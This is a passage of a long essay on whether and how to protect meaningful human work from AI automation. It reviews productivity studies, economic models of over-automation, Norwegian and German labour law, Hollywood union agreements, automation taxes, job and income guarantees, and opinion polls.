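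*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, though some other methods gave smaller and less certain results. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains unclear.

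The developers don't seem to have gained free time. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The mix of work shifted somewhat toward new features, which grew by a factor of 2.1, and bug fixes, which grew by a factor of 2.6. Maintenance, such as updating documentation, grew by a factor of 1.8, in line with the total. Building features may well be more interesting than maintenance, but by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, so a developer who delivered twice as many features had not necessarily designed twice as many.

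Code review suffered most. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Colleagues also teach one another through code review, so the company may have lost some human contact as well as scrutiny. The data did not cover satisfaction, meetings or mentoring, and some of the saved time may have gone into work that left no trace in the code.

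The target doesn't explain everything, because output barely changed when the company announced it and rose only as individual developers started using AI. People can also fill the saved time themselves. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) report on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed staff two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Counts explains in an article for the University of California that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which the researchers describe people running several AI agents at once and reviving long-postponed tasks.

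A wider range of tasks could make a job more meaningful, since Hackman and Oldham's formula includes skill variety. But Ranganathan and Ye also found mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. They studied only one company and had no comparison group, so they can't show how common this is. When *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, many said they did the same tasks faster.

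A promise to use AI for tedious work is therefore incomplete without a rule for how the saved time will be used. Otherwise, an employee who spends the saved time sketching may look unproductive next to a colleague who doubles his invoices.

### Can firms automate more than they want to?

Each firm might automate as much as it can, even if it would prefer that all firms automate less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this can happen when laid-off workers are also customers.

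Suppose ten similar firms pay $20 for an hour of work that AI could do for $10. A worker who loses that hour replaces a quarter of the lost wage through another job or benefits, and workers spend 80% of their income on these firms' products. Each automated hour then removes 0.8 × 0.75 × $20 = $12 of sales. The ten firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated loses only $1.20 in sales. It saves $10 on labor, for a net gain of $8.80.

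The other nine firms reason the same way. Once all ten have automated, each saves $10 an hour but loses $12 in sales, and is $2 worse off than if nobody had automated. In general, let w be the wage, c the cost of the AI, N the number of firms, λ (lambda) the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η (eta) the share of lost wages that they replace. A firm gains by automating if:

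w − c > λ(1 − η)w / N

The firms gain as a group only if:

w − c > λ(1 − η)w

Firms would automate too much even if they foresaw the damage, because automating is more profitable whatever the others do. A firm that promised to hold back would gain by breaking its promise. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist would bear all of it, and so would stop automating at the right point.

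Few groups of ten firms receive 80% of their workers' spending. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's more moderate illustrative numbers, some automation benefits the firms jointly. But if each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms in a highly competitive market still automate twice as much as is best for them jointly. Investment might also replace the lost spending. Automation shifts income to owners, who save more of it, and lower interest rates would normally turn those savings into investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this can fail when rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are permanent. The trap is therefore a real possibility, but its size depends on how the wider economy responds.

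Its logic applies only partly to meaning. If a worker accepts lower pay because she loves a task, the firm that automates the task loses that discount itself. Rivals don't bear the loss, as they do with lost sales, so it creates no trap. Gans's model is an exception, because in it an invention can make work less meaningful even at firms that never adopt the invention.

The trap also gives firms no joint reason to favour meaningful tasks. A designer who earns $20 an hour for invoicing spends as much in the shops as one who earns $20 for sketching. Her love of the work would save her job only if she were willing to do it for much lower pay. In the example, a firm would keep her only if she accepted about $10.64 an hour, which is 64 cents more than the machine costs.

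Meaning could matter much more in a rival model from *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026). In that model, local service firms all use AI but choose whether to keep a team of specialists alongside it. The team improves the service, so the firm can charge more and keep a larger share of each dollar after paying for the AI. But the firm has to pay the team even when business is slow.

Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales, and a firm without one keeps 60 cents. A team costs $20,000 a month, and its members spend half of that at other local firms. Each firm's sales are $105,000 if all firms have teams and $95,000 if none do. There are so many firms that one firm's choice doesn't noticeably change the total.

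| The firm's monthly profit | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps a team | $64,000 | $56,000 |
| It automates | $63,000 | $57,000 |

Firms in this market keep their teams if the others keep theirs, and automate if the others automate. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns $7,000 more when they all have teams. If team members valued the work enough to accept $2,000 a month less in total, a firm could keep its team even when all the others had automated, and earn $58,000 instead of the $57,000 it would earn by automating. Universal automation would then no longer be stable.

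The two models differ on whether human work can last without continued support once firms have restored it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm gains by automating whenever the saving exceeds its own share of the lost sales, so only a lasting change in incentives would stop it. In *The Reverse Big Push*, temporary support can be enough, largely because the model assumes that customers get something extra from a human team and will pay for it.

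### Will customers pay for a person?

The economist Anton Korinek uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep because others want a human to do it, even when a machine could. A priest or a judge might have such a job. The designer would have one if enough clients wanted sketches by a person.

Cheaper AI has two opposite effects on that demand. A hand-drawn sketch at $20 used to cost twice as much as a machine-made one at $10. Now the machine-made one costs $1, so the hand-drawn one costs twenty times as much. But clients also save money on machine-made sketches, which they can spend on hand-drawn ones. The studio's clients used to pay $200 a day for 20 sketches. They could now buy eight from the designer at $20 each and twelve from the machine at $1 each, for a total of $172. The $160 for the designer's sketches would cover her whole wage, and the clients would still save $28.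 But they could also buy all 20 from the machine for $20, so they would have to want her eight sketches enough to pay another $152.

Clients might want people involved because a person does the job better, or simply because they want a person to do it. The first reason is less secure, since the advantage of involving a person could shrink as AI improves. Banerjee and Wang cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist stayed involved than when AI worked alone. This supports Banerjee and Wang's assumption that teams improve a service, but we can't learn from it what clients would pay for reassurance that has no effect on the result.

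Chess is a better example of lasting demand. Computers have been far stronger than the best players for many years, yet people still watch humans play each other because they care about the contest. But a few players can entertain millions of people, so this demand can last without supporting many jobs. Demand for human teachers or nurses would support far more, since each can look after only a limited number of people.

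Customers also need to know that they are getting what they pay for. Unlike an audience watching a pianist, a client buying a logo can't easily tell who made it. If a rival could pass off a machine-made sketch as hand-drawn and charge $15, honest studios would struggle to get $20.

The distribution of income also matters. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that when automation makes owners richer, they spend the extra money on luxuries instead of mass-market goods. Hand-drawn sketches could be one of those luxuries. Profits from automation might then pay for human work elsewhere in the economy, but the people doing that work would depend on the tastes of the rich.

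The work customers want a person to do may not be the work that people find meaningful. A client may insist on discussing a logo with a person but not care who draws it. If the designer loves drawing and dreads meetings, the studio will keep her for the meetings and give the sketches to the AI.

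## Which laws, taxes and agreements could bring it about?

A studio that pays its designer to draw when a machine would do it for less needs either outside money or a rule that binds its competitors too. Governments and unions can provide both. Most existing rules were written with health, pay or consumers in mind, so they protect meaningful work only where it overlaps with those aims.

### Duties to design good jobs

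Norway has come close to making meaningful work a legal duty. The *Working Environment Act*, in the English text from the labour inspectorate (Arbeidstilsynet), lists a "healthy and meaningful working situation" among its purposes. Employers must emphasise self-determination and professional responsibility when they design a job. As far as possible, they must also give workers variety and a sense of how their assignments fit together. These duties correspond to autonomy, skill variety and task identity, three of the five features in Hackman and Oldham's formula. Employers must also try to arrange work so that employees have contact with one another, which the formula leaves out.

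Employees in Norway have a right to help design the systems that their employer uses to plan and carry out work, which would presumably include AI. They can't sign away their rights under the Act unless it expressly allows them to. A designer who cared little about variety could therefore accept a monotonous job for an extra $5 an hour only if the job still met the legal minimum.

An inspector only needs to know whether the designer's job has enough variety and autonomy, not how much she loves drawing. The Norwegian duties would give the designer a good argument against a job in which she only finished what an AI produced. She would have a weaker argument against a job in which she directed the AI, and the duties would not entitle her to keep drawing.

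The inspectorate can order employers to comply and fine them if they don't. But it is much harder to prove that an employer hasn't made a job varied "as far as possible" than to prove that a saw has no guard. In a randomised trial of inspections and guidance in Norwegian home care, Indregard and colleagues (2024) found no clear effect on sick leave, though sick leave is only an indirect measure of how meaningful work is. The Act also didn't stop robots from making Norwegian workers more afraid of being replaced, and its requirement for variety no longer applies once an employer abolishes a job.

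Employers in the European Union have a narrower duty. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety, in its updated version (European Union, 2008), requires them to adapt work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotony and "work at a predetermined work-rate". Member states can set stricter rules but not looser ones, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency.

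The clause on work rates might help a designer who has to finish sketches as fast as software produces them. But monotonous work isn't always meaningless. An employer could comply by automating a dull stocktake that was two colleagues' only chance to talk. The clause also wouldn't stop the employer from automating varied and absorbing work.

### A say for workers' representatives

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a legal share in certain company decisions, known as codetermination. For example, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. Since 2021, employers have also had to consult the council about plans to use AI, and the council can call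 in an expert at the employer's expense.

A works council therefore has more power over software that records how fast the designer works than over software that takes over her sketching. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The company couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so the council's right to a say over monitoring didn't apply.

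Councils can still use their existing powers to bargain over which tasks people keep. A council might accept record-keeping software if the employer agrees to let designers choose which sketches they draw themselves. Nobody would have to score the tasks, because the council could ask its members which ones they want to keep. But it would have to represent all of them, and they might disagree. The Austrian factory workers who ranked assembly tasks agreed very little about which ones they wanted to keep, and a council in that position might prefer to negotiate a bonus.

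Studies of worker representation suggest that it would bring only small gains. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examined a Finnish law that, from 1991, gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decision-making. The paper found no effect on how often people quit and at most small improvements in job quality. The effects were similarly limited when Finland extended shop-floor representation in 2008.

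Worker representatives on company boards don't seem to keep machines out. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 German reform that ended compulsory board seats for workers at some newly founded companies. Companies that still had worker directors invested in more capital than those without. But worker directors were a minority on these boards and had no veto over who did which task. A works council with a veto over the division of tasks between people and AI might achieve more, or it might use the veto mainly to protect jobs and pay.

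### What Hollywood's unions negotiated

American screenwriters have won more specific protection through collective bargaining. The Writers Guild of America's guide *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the terms of the guild's 2023 agreement with the studios. AI can't count as a writer. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated, and it can't require them to use AI. Writers can choose to use AI if the studio consents.

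The payment term may be the most important. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $60,000 for a rewrite. Without the agreement, it could generate a draft with AI at almost no cost, hire a writer to rewrite it, and save $40,000. Under the agreement, it has to treat the writer as the first writer and pay her $100,000, so it saves nothing by using AI for the first draft. The union removed the incentive without having to measure how much writers enjoy inventing a story.

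The union and the studios kept all of these terms in a new agreement that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA, the main addition on AI is that a studio must notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment for the writers.

These terms protect a writer once a studio hires her, but they don't require the studio to hire anyone. The union reports that there are fewer jobs because the industry has contracted. Another clause in the agreement requires some series to employ at least two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. Such a minimum could keep writers employed even if AI could do more of their work, but only on the series that studios decide to make.

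Few workers have the bargaining power to get a deal like this. According to Screen Daily, the 2023 agreement followed a 148-day strike. If studios can one day make popular series without writers, a strike will cost them less.

Actors have negotiated conditions for replacing them with AI-generated characters. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't based on a recognisable actor. Producers agreed not to plan on using a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must also notify the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and bargain over the use.

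This puts the burden of proof on the employer, so an actor doesn't have to show that a role is meaningful to her. But TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that the two sides didn't define the test of "significant additional value". An arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts.

If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the pay an actor would have received. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic $5,000. If the union won damages in half of all cases, and damages were limited to the actor's pay, breaking the rules would cost an average of $30,000, less than hiring the actor. With damages of $100,000, the average would rise to $55,000, more than hiring the actor.

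The agreement protects actors' pay and consent more clearly than it protects the work of acting. A synthetic performer must bring significant additional value over both a live performance and a digital replica of a real actor, because the agreement lets replicas count as human performance in this comparison. An actor may be paid for a scene that her replica plays. She keeps the income and the right to refuse, but because she doesn't perform the scene herself, she may lose the part of the job she loves.

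In 2025 SAG-AFTRA members approved a similar deal for commercials, a three-year contract that sets rules on consent and payment when advertisers use AI.

### Taxing machines or taxing lost meaning

Taxes can influence what employers automate without negotiations over each task. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American labor was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms.

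Suppose an employer pays $20 for an hour of work. Of that, $5 goes in tax and the worker keeps $15, the least they would accept. A machine could do the same work for $19, including $1 of tax, so the employer saves $1 by using it. But the machine uses $18 of resources to replace work that the worker would have done for $15, so society loses $3. The government bears this loss, because it collects $4 less in tax while the employer gains only $1.

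The loss is larger if the worker also earns a rent. In the model, people supply labor until:

cost to the worker of one more hour = w × (1 − ρ) × (1 − τ)

Here w is the wage the employer pays, τ (tau) is the tax rate, and ρ (rho) is the gap created by labor market problems, such as bargaining that pushes pay above the least people would accept. With a wage of $20, a tax rate of 25% and a ρ of 10%, the hour costs the worker only $13.50, and replacing her with the same machine wastes $4.50.

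Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how different taxes would change employment. In the table, an automation tax is an extra charge on machines in tasks where people have the comparative advantage.

| Reform | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Increase in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal taxes on labor and capital | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | 4.02% |
| Automation tax only | Unchanged | 10% (unchanged) | 10.15% | 1.14% |
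| Automation tax and lower capital tax | Unchanged | 8.39% | 12.9% | 1.59% |

With the 10.15% automation tax, firms would automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15%. The $19 machine saves 5%, so the worker would keep her job. Firms gain very little from the last few tasks they automate, because the machine is barely cheaper than the person. Preventing that automation therefore keeps people in work and reduces output only slightly.

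A general tax on capital is less precise because it also discourages a factory from upgrading a robot that does work no person should do, so the third reform lowers the tax on capital while taxing automation more. Even the optimal taxes would bring gains worth only about 0.38% of consumption.

The United States has since moved further from these recommendations. A law passed in 2025 again lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). For a company taxed at 21%, deducting a $100,000 machine at once saves $21,000, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the equivalent of about $19,100 today at 5% interest. Companies could already deduct wages at once, so this rule alone doesn't favour machines, but wages are also subject to payroll and income taxes.

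The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that the case for taxing automation overlooks the useful work people can do once a machine frees them from a task. In the model, displaced workers can move to other tasks, but they push down wages there, so some people stop working. The objection is stronger if AI also creates many new tasks. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. This concern applies more to a general tax on equipment than to one limited to barely profitable automation.

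None of these taxes depends on whether a task is meaningful or tedious. An automation tax would make it more expensive to automate the sketching a designer loves, but also the invoicing she would be glad to lose.

The obvious alternative is to tax employers according to how much meaning a machine removes. But a tax equal to the full value of the meaning would often be wrong, because some of that value may already be reflected in the worker's pay. The right tax on replacing a worker is:

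tax = her pay − the least she would accept + any net loss to others

The two workers in the earlier comparison of rents would each do a meaningful job for $14 an hour, $6 less than they could earn in neutral work. One earns $14 and the other $24. Ignoring effects on other people, the right tax is zero for the first worker and $10 an hour for the second, although their work is equally meaningful.

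A $6 tax would lead to the wrong decision in both jobs. If a machine could do the first job for $12, the tax would raise the cost to $18 and the employer would keep the worker, even though she could do equally well elsewhere. If a machine could do the second job for $15, the tax would raise the cost to only $21, and the employer would replace someone who would have done the job for $14.

To set the right tax, the government would need to know the lowest pay each worker would accept. Payslips don't show this, and workers would have reason to misstate it. The government would also need to estimate any loss to other people, including the loss Gans describes when a machine makes workers feel replaceable even at firms that never buy it.

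A tax on machines needs less information but is still hard to apply to AI. A design studio may use the same software for sketches and invoices, and the same subscription could help a designer with her work and later replace her. Taxing infrastructure avoids having to sort these uses. According to the Tax Foundation, members of Congress have proposed taxing new data centers, partly because of AI's effects on the labor market. Such a tax would be easier to collect, but it would fall equally on AI that writes film scripts and AI that finds tumors.

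### Steering what people invent

Governments can also try to influence which machines get built. In a paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues define it as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They argue that only technology that creates new tasks is sure to do this, and they compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives untrained workers exact instructions, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is new work that needs new skills.

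The government has the most influence over work it pays for. Public insurance programs cover 43% of American health spending, so they could pay for care by nurses who use AI to do more advanced work. A 2009 law used financial incentives and penalties to get American hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But that law spread a technology that already existed, which is easier than predicting how a new one will change people's jobs.

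Governments can also fund research on AI that works well with people, or offer prizes for developing it. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer competitions to detailed specifications because officials may not know in advance which design will work. The US federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. A few American technology companies were expected to invest far more, $581 billion, in 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by the Tax Foundation.

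In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, Gans doubts that anyone can tell beforehand which technologies will help workers. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that lets more people do skilled work can lower the pay of those who already do it. Education has the same effect, yet few people would call it anti-worker. Gans would rather start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. One candidate, based on his own models, is the meaning that workers lose when an invention makes them replaceable.

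The case for a market failure is also uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues rely partly on informal evidence that firms aren't investing in pro-worker tools. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment".

Even a successful policy might not make work more meaningful, because Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly define value only as market value. They compare air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 a year, with school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000. The controllers earn more because their expertise is scarce, but a crossing guard who knows the children may find her work just as meaningful.

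Skill and meaning sometimes go together. A mechanic who follows a machine's instructions loses autonomy and variety as well as pay, and would probably find her job less meaningful. But the near-zero correlation between pay and meaningfulness in Britain suggests the link is weak overall. New tasks can also be low-skilled and poorly paid, like the warehousing and delivery work that made up most of the more than 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024.

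A policy aimed at meaningful work could judge AI tools by how they change the whole job, for instance by testing whether mechanics still control the diagnosis. Researchers could run such tests before a public hospital or school buys a tool, but they would still have to ask people months later how they felt.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) give a reason the goal might change over time. In their model, steering technology toward helping workers is more useful when governments are bad at redistributing income. As machines reduce the value of labor, steering at first becomes more important, but beyond a certain point redistribution works better. If labor eventually has little economic value, they argue, innovation should aim to improve human well-being rather than labor productivity. A tool that made drawing more absorbing could then be worth funding even if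 it made nobody more productive.

### Reserving tasks for people

A government can forbid AI to do a task. In 2025 Illinois banned companies and individuals from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks such as keeping records, though in certain cases they need the client's consent.

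Under the law, therapists keep the conversations and can hand much of the paperwork to AI, which resembles dividing work by how meaningful it is. But the law was meant to protect clients, so the main argument for it would no longer hold if AI therapy proved safe and effective, however much therapists valued their work.

To enforce such a ban, officials have to define the task, but they don't have to measure how meaningful it is. The definition can be hard to apply, because people can tell a general chatbot about their problems without anyone calling it therapy. The ban may also leave people without help if they can't afford a therapist. Licensing has similar drawbacks. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, research generally finds that it raises prices and has at best mixed effects on quality. A law that reserved sketching for people would be even harder to justify, because a bad logo rarely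 harms anyone.

Mathematicians have tried to protect their work through professional rules instead. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published by Quanta Magazine in November 2026, describes a dispute over who gets credit for proofs. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose that AI contributed.

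Authorship rules decide who gets credit but don't control who does the work, so a mathematician may still let AI find the proof. A company that doesn't need academic recognition can ignore the rules. Journals also have to rely largely on authors to say what they did themselves.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

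If mathematicians find meaning mainly in understanding, AI could leave much of that meaning intact, because a person can understand a proof that a machine discovered. A university could encourage such understanding by rewarding people who explain proofs well. But someone who has spent ten years hoping to be the first to solve a problem loses that chance when AI solves it, whoever gets the credit. Companies could leave some problems for people, but one company's restraint would achieve little if another company's AI solved them.

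### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed incomes

If the market doesn't pay for meaningful work, the state can pay people to do it through a job guarantee, or give them a basic income large enough to let them do it unpaid. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, argues that the choice depends on whether work provides meaning that people can't get elsewhere. If it does, a job guarantee protects a source of meaning that a basic income can't replace.

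Suppose the designer can no longer earn a living from sketching, and the state is willing to spend $160 a day on her. It could employ her to sketch for eight hours, or give her the money unconditionally. If she values the drawing itself, she can draw just as much with the unconditional payment, and she can stop when she gets tired. A guaranteed job is better for her only if it adds something, such as colleagues, a timetable or the knowledge that somebody needs her sketches.

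Losing work can do more than reduce income. Susskind describes a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. People became apathetic, borrowed fewer library books and stopped going to cultural events, although they had more time for both. Poverty may explain some of this, but later studies have found that unemployment substantially lowers well-being even after accounting for lost income.

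*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount in cash without work, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. Afterwards, 66% of those who had worked were willing to work temporarily for no pay. But the refugees had few other ways to spend their time, so a job might benefit people less where they have more choice.

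In 2020, a job guarantee programme in Marienthal began offering jobs to local people who had been out of work for a long time. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2023) found improvements in participants' income and well-being, including their social contacts and sense of purpose, but not in their physical health. The programme was small, and a national one would have to find useful work for far more people. A guaranteed job could feel pointless if nobody wanted what it produced.

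Cash alone has had less effect on how people work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments reduced work by about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week, and most of the extra time went to leisure. Recipients didn't move to better jobs. But the payments were temporary and too small for most people to live on, so the trial can't show what people would do if they never needed to work again.

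The results also differ from the predictions of many workers in Jacobs's survey, who expected to volunteer or care for others. Some may have been too optimistic, although the survey offered much more money than the experiment did.

A third option is to pay people who already know which work they find meaningful. In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week and compared them with applicants who didn't receive it. The government's evaluation found that recipients spent more time on their art. Officials didn't have to judge how meaningful each painting was, but they had to decide who counted as an artist, and a designer employed by a commercial studio might not qualify.

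The cost of a job guarantee depends on how many people take part. In a town of 1,000 adults, giving every adult $20,000 a year would cost $20 million before any came back in taxes. If only 50 people wanted a guaranteed job at that wage, their pay would total $1 million a year, plus management costs. If AI left most of the town without work, the difference in cost between the two policies would shrink, and the town might need hundreds of managers and projects.

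Susskind cautions that today's evidence may not apply to a world where most people have no job. Work is now central to most adults' lives, but some ancient Greek philosophers thought manual work was unfit for a citizen. If unemployment were normal, losing a job might carry less shame, and people might build other institutions to give them company and purpose. A government could also both guarantee an income and offer a job to anyone who still wants one.

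The table compares what each instrument would require a government, union or profession to know, and how well it has worked so far.

| Instrument | Information needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work-design duties | How much variety, autonomy and contact a job offers | No clear effect of inspections on sick leave in one Norwegian trial; effect on meaning unknown |
| Works councils and worker directors | What employees want to keep | At most small gains in job quality in Finland; no sign of less investment in Germany |
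| Collective agreements on AI | Whether a person or an AI produced the work | Hollywood writers kept their 2023 terms in 2026; effect on meaning unknown |
| Automation tax | Whether a machine is replacing people in a task | Estimates from a model only |
| Tax on lost meaning | The least each worker would accept, and effects on others | Untested |
| Steering research | How a future tool will change whole jobs | Public incentives have spread technology quickly, but not with meaning as the goal |
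| Legal bans on AI | A workable definition of the task | Illinois's ban is recent; licensing often raises prices |
| Authorship rules | What the human authors contributed | Widespread disclosure of AI use, but companies disagree about credit |
| Job guarantee | Who wants a job, and what work is useful | Well-being rose in small programmes in Bangladesh and Austria |
| Income guarantee | Who is eligible | More leisure and no better jobs in an American trial |
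| Income for artists | Who counts as an artist | Irish recipients spent more time on their art |

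## Who would support it, who would object, and do the objections hold?

Most of these measures need either a legislative majority or a union strong enough to bargain for them. Many Americans tell pollsters they worry about what AI will do to the meaning of work, but that doesn't show they would accept higher prices or lower pay to protect it.

### What people say in polls

Much of the evidence that people are worried comes from *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In it, 83% of respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. Among workers, 70% called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose.

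The survey also found that 65% of adults thought people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their work. But someone could agree with that and still expect AI to make work more meaningful, or think employers should decide how to use it.

60% agreed that workers must adapt to AI themselves rather than expect outside help, and 59% agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, so at least 19% agreed with both. Only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would ensure this. People who want to protect meaningful tasks may therefore not trust the state to do it.

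In other polls, people had to choose between statements, so the results depend heavily on the wording. The table covers questions from an earlier Elon University poll, Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026); Ipsos (2026); Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026); and Economic Innovation Group's *The American Worker Project 2025 Topline* (2025).

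| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | US adults | AI will replace people in most tasks and undermine purpose, or free them from most routine tasks and help them find it | 64% to 36% |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | 1,533 people in the workforce | AI will make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, or improve it by taking repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones | 67% to 30% |
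| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Help workers who lose their jobs to AI even if it limits tech profits, or encourage innovation even if it eliminates jobs | 58% to 20% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | The same 6,594 people | Create good-paying jobs for displaced workers, give people money directly, or do neither | 54%, 17% and 15% |
| Economic Innovation Group, August 2025 | 1,512 people working or looking for work | Somewhat longer hours for much higher earnings, or fewer hours for the same earnings | 56% to 42% |

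One statement in Rainie and Anderson's question describes AI taking most tasks and the other describes it taking most routine tasks, so people were also choosing between forecasts of what AI will do. Someone who wants AI to do the dull work and leave the rest could agree with both. The pessimistic option in the Ipsos question is about jobs and pressure, and doesn't mention meaning.

Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked about help for workers that tech companies, rather than respondents, would pay for. Its question about jobs and direct payments is more informative, because Trump voters (51%) were almost as likely as Harris voters (57%) to prefer creating jobs. That suggests a job guarantee would be more popular than a basic income, but respondents were choosing "good-paying" jobs and weren't told what the work would involve. AI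 ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in the firm's January survey, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

The Economic Innovation Group's survey came closest to measuring how people weigh pay against other goals. Most people would work longer for much higher earnings, but 51% preferred a stable career with one employer even if their earnings grew more slowly, while 42% preferred the reverse. Respondents also chose what officials should do first to improve workers' lives, from a list that didn't include meaningful work. Of them, 41% chose cheaper everyday essentials and 5% chose making it easier to join a union.

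In the same survey, 43% of respondents supported tariffs, which also protect some people's work by making customers pay more. Only 32% were willing to accept higher prices for everyday items because of tariffs. Opinions about tariffs depend partly on opinions of President Trump, so this is only a rough guide to how people would react to a rule about AI.

None of these polls asked whether people would accept a specific cost in return for more meaningful work. A better question would specify the task, the rule and the price, such as "Should architects have the right to design houses themselves if this added $2,000 to the cost of a house?" Voters may not think of such a rule unless someone suggests it. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), people answering in their own words often compared AI with earlier technologies and expected workers to learn new skills.

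### Who gains and who pays?

Workers who already have meaningful tasks would gain the most from a rule that protects those tasks. They tend to live in better-off households. In YouGov's *Meaningful Jobs* (2025), 62% of workers with family incomes of at least $100,000 found all or most of their job meaningful, compared with 40% of those below $50,000. Each group had only about 180 people, and family income includes a partner's pay, so the gap may not conflict with the near-zero correlation between pay and meaningfulness in Britain.

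Poorer workers don't seem to care less about meaning. Jacobs found that people's reasons for valuing work varied very little by income or between blue-collar and white-collar jobs. Among low-income workers, 21% would keep working even if offered 120% of their salary to stop, compared with 22% of high-income workers. Someone who wants a meaningful job but has a tedious one would gain more from a rule that directs AI toward tedious tasks, provided she kept her job after AI took over those tasks.

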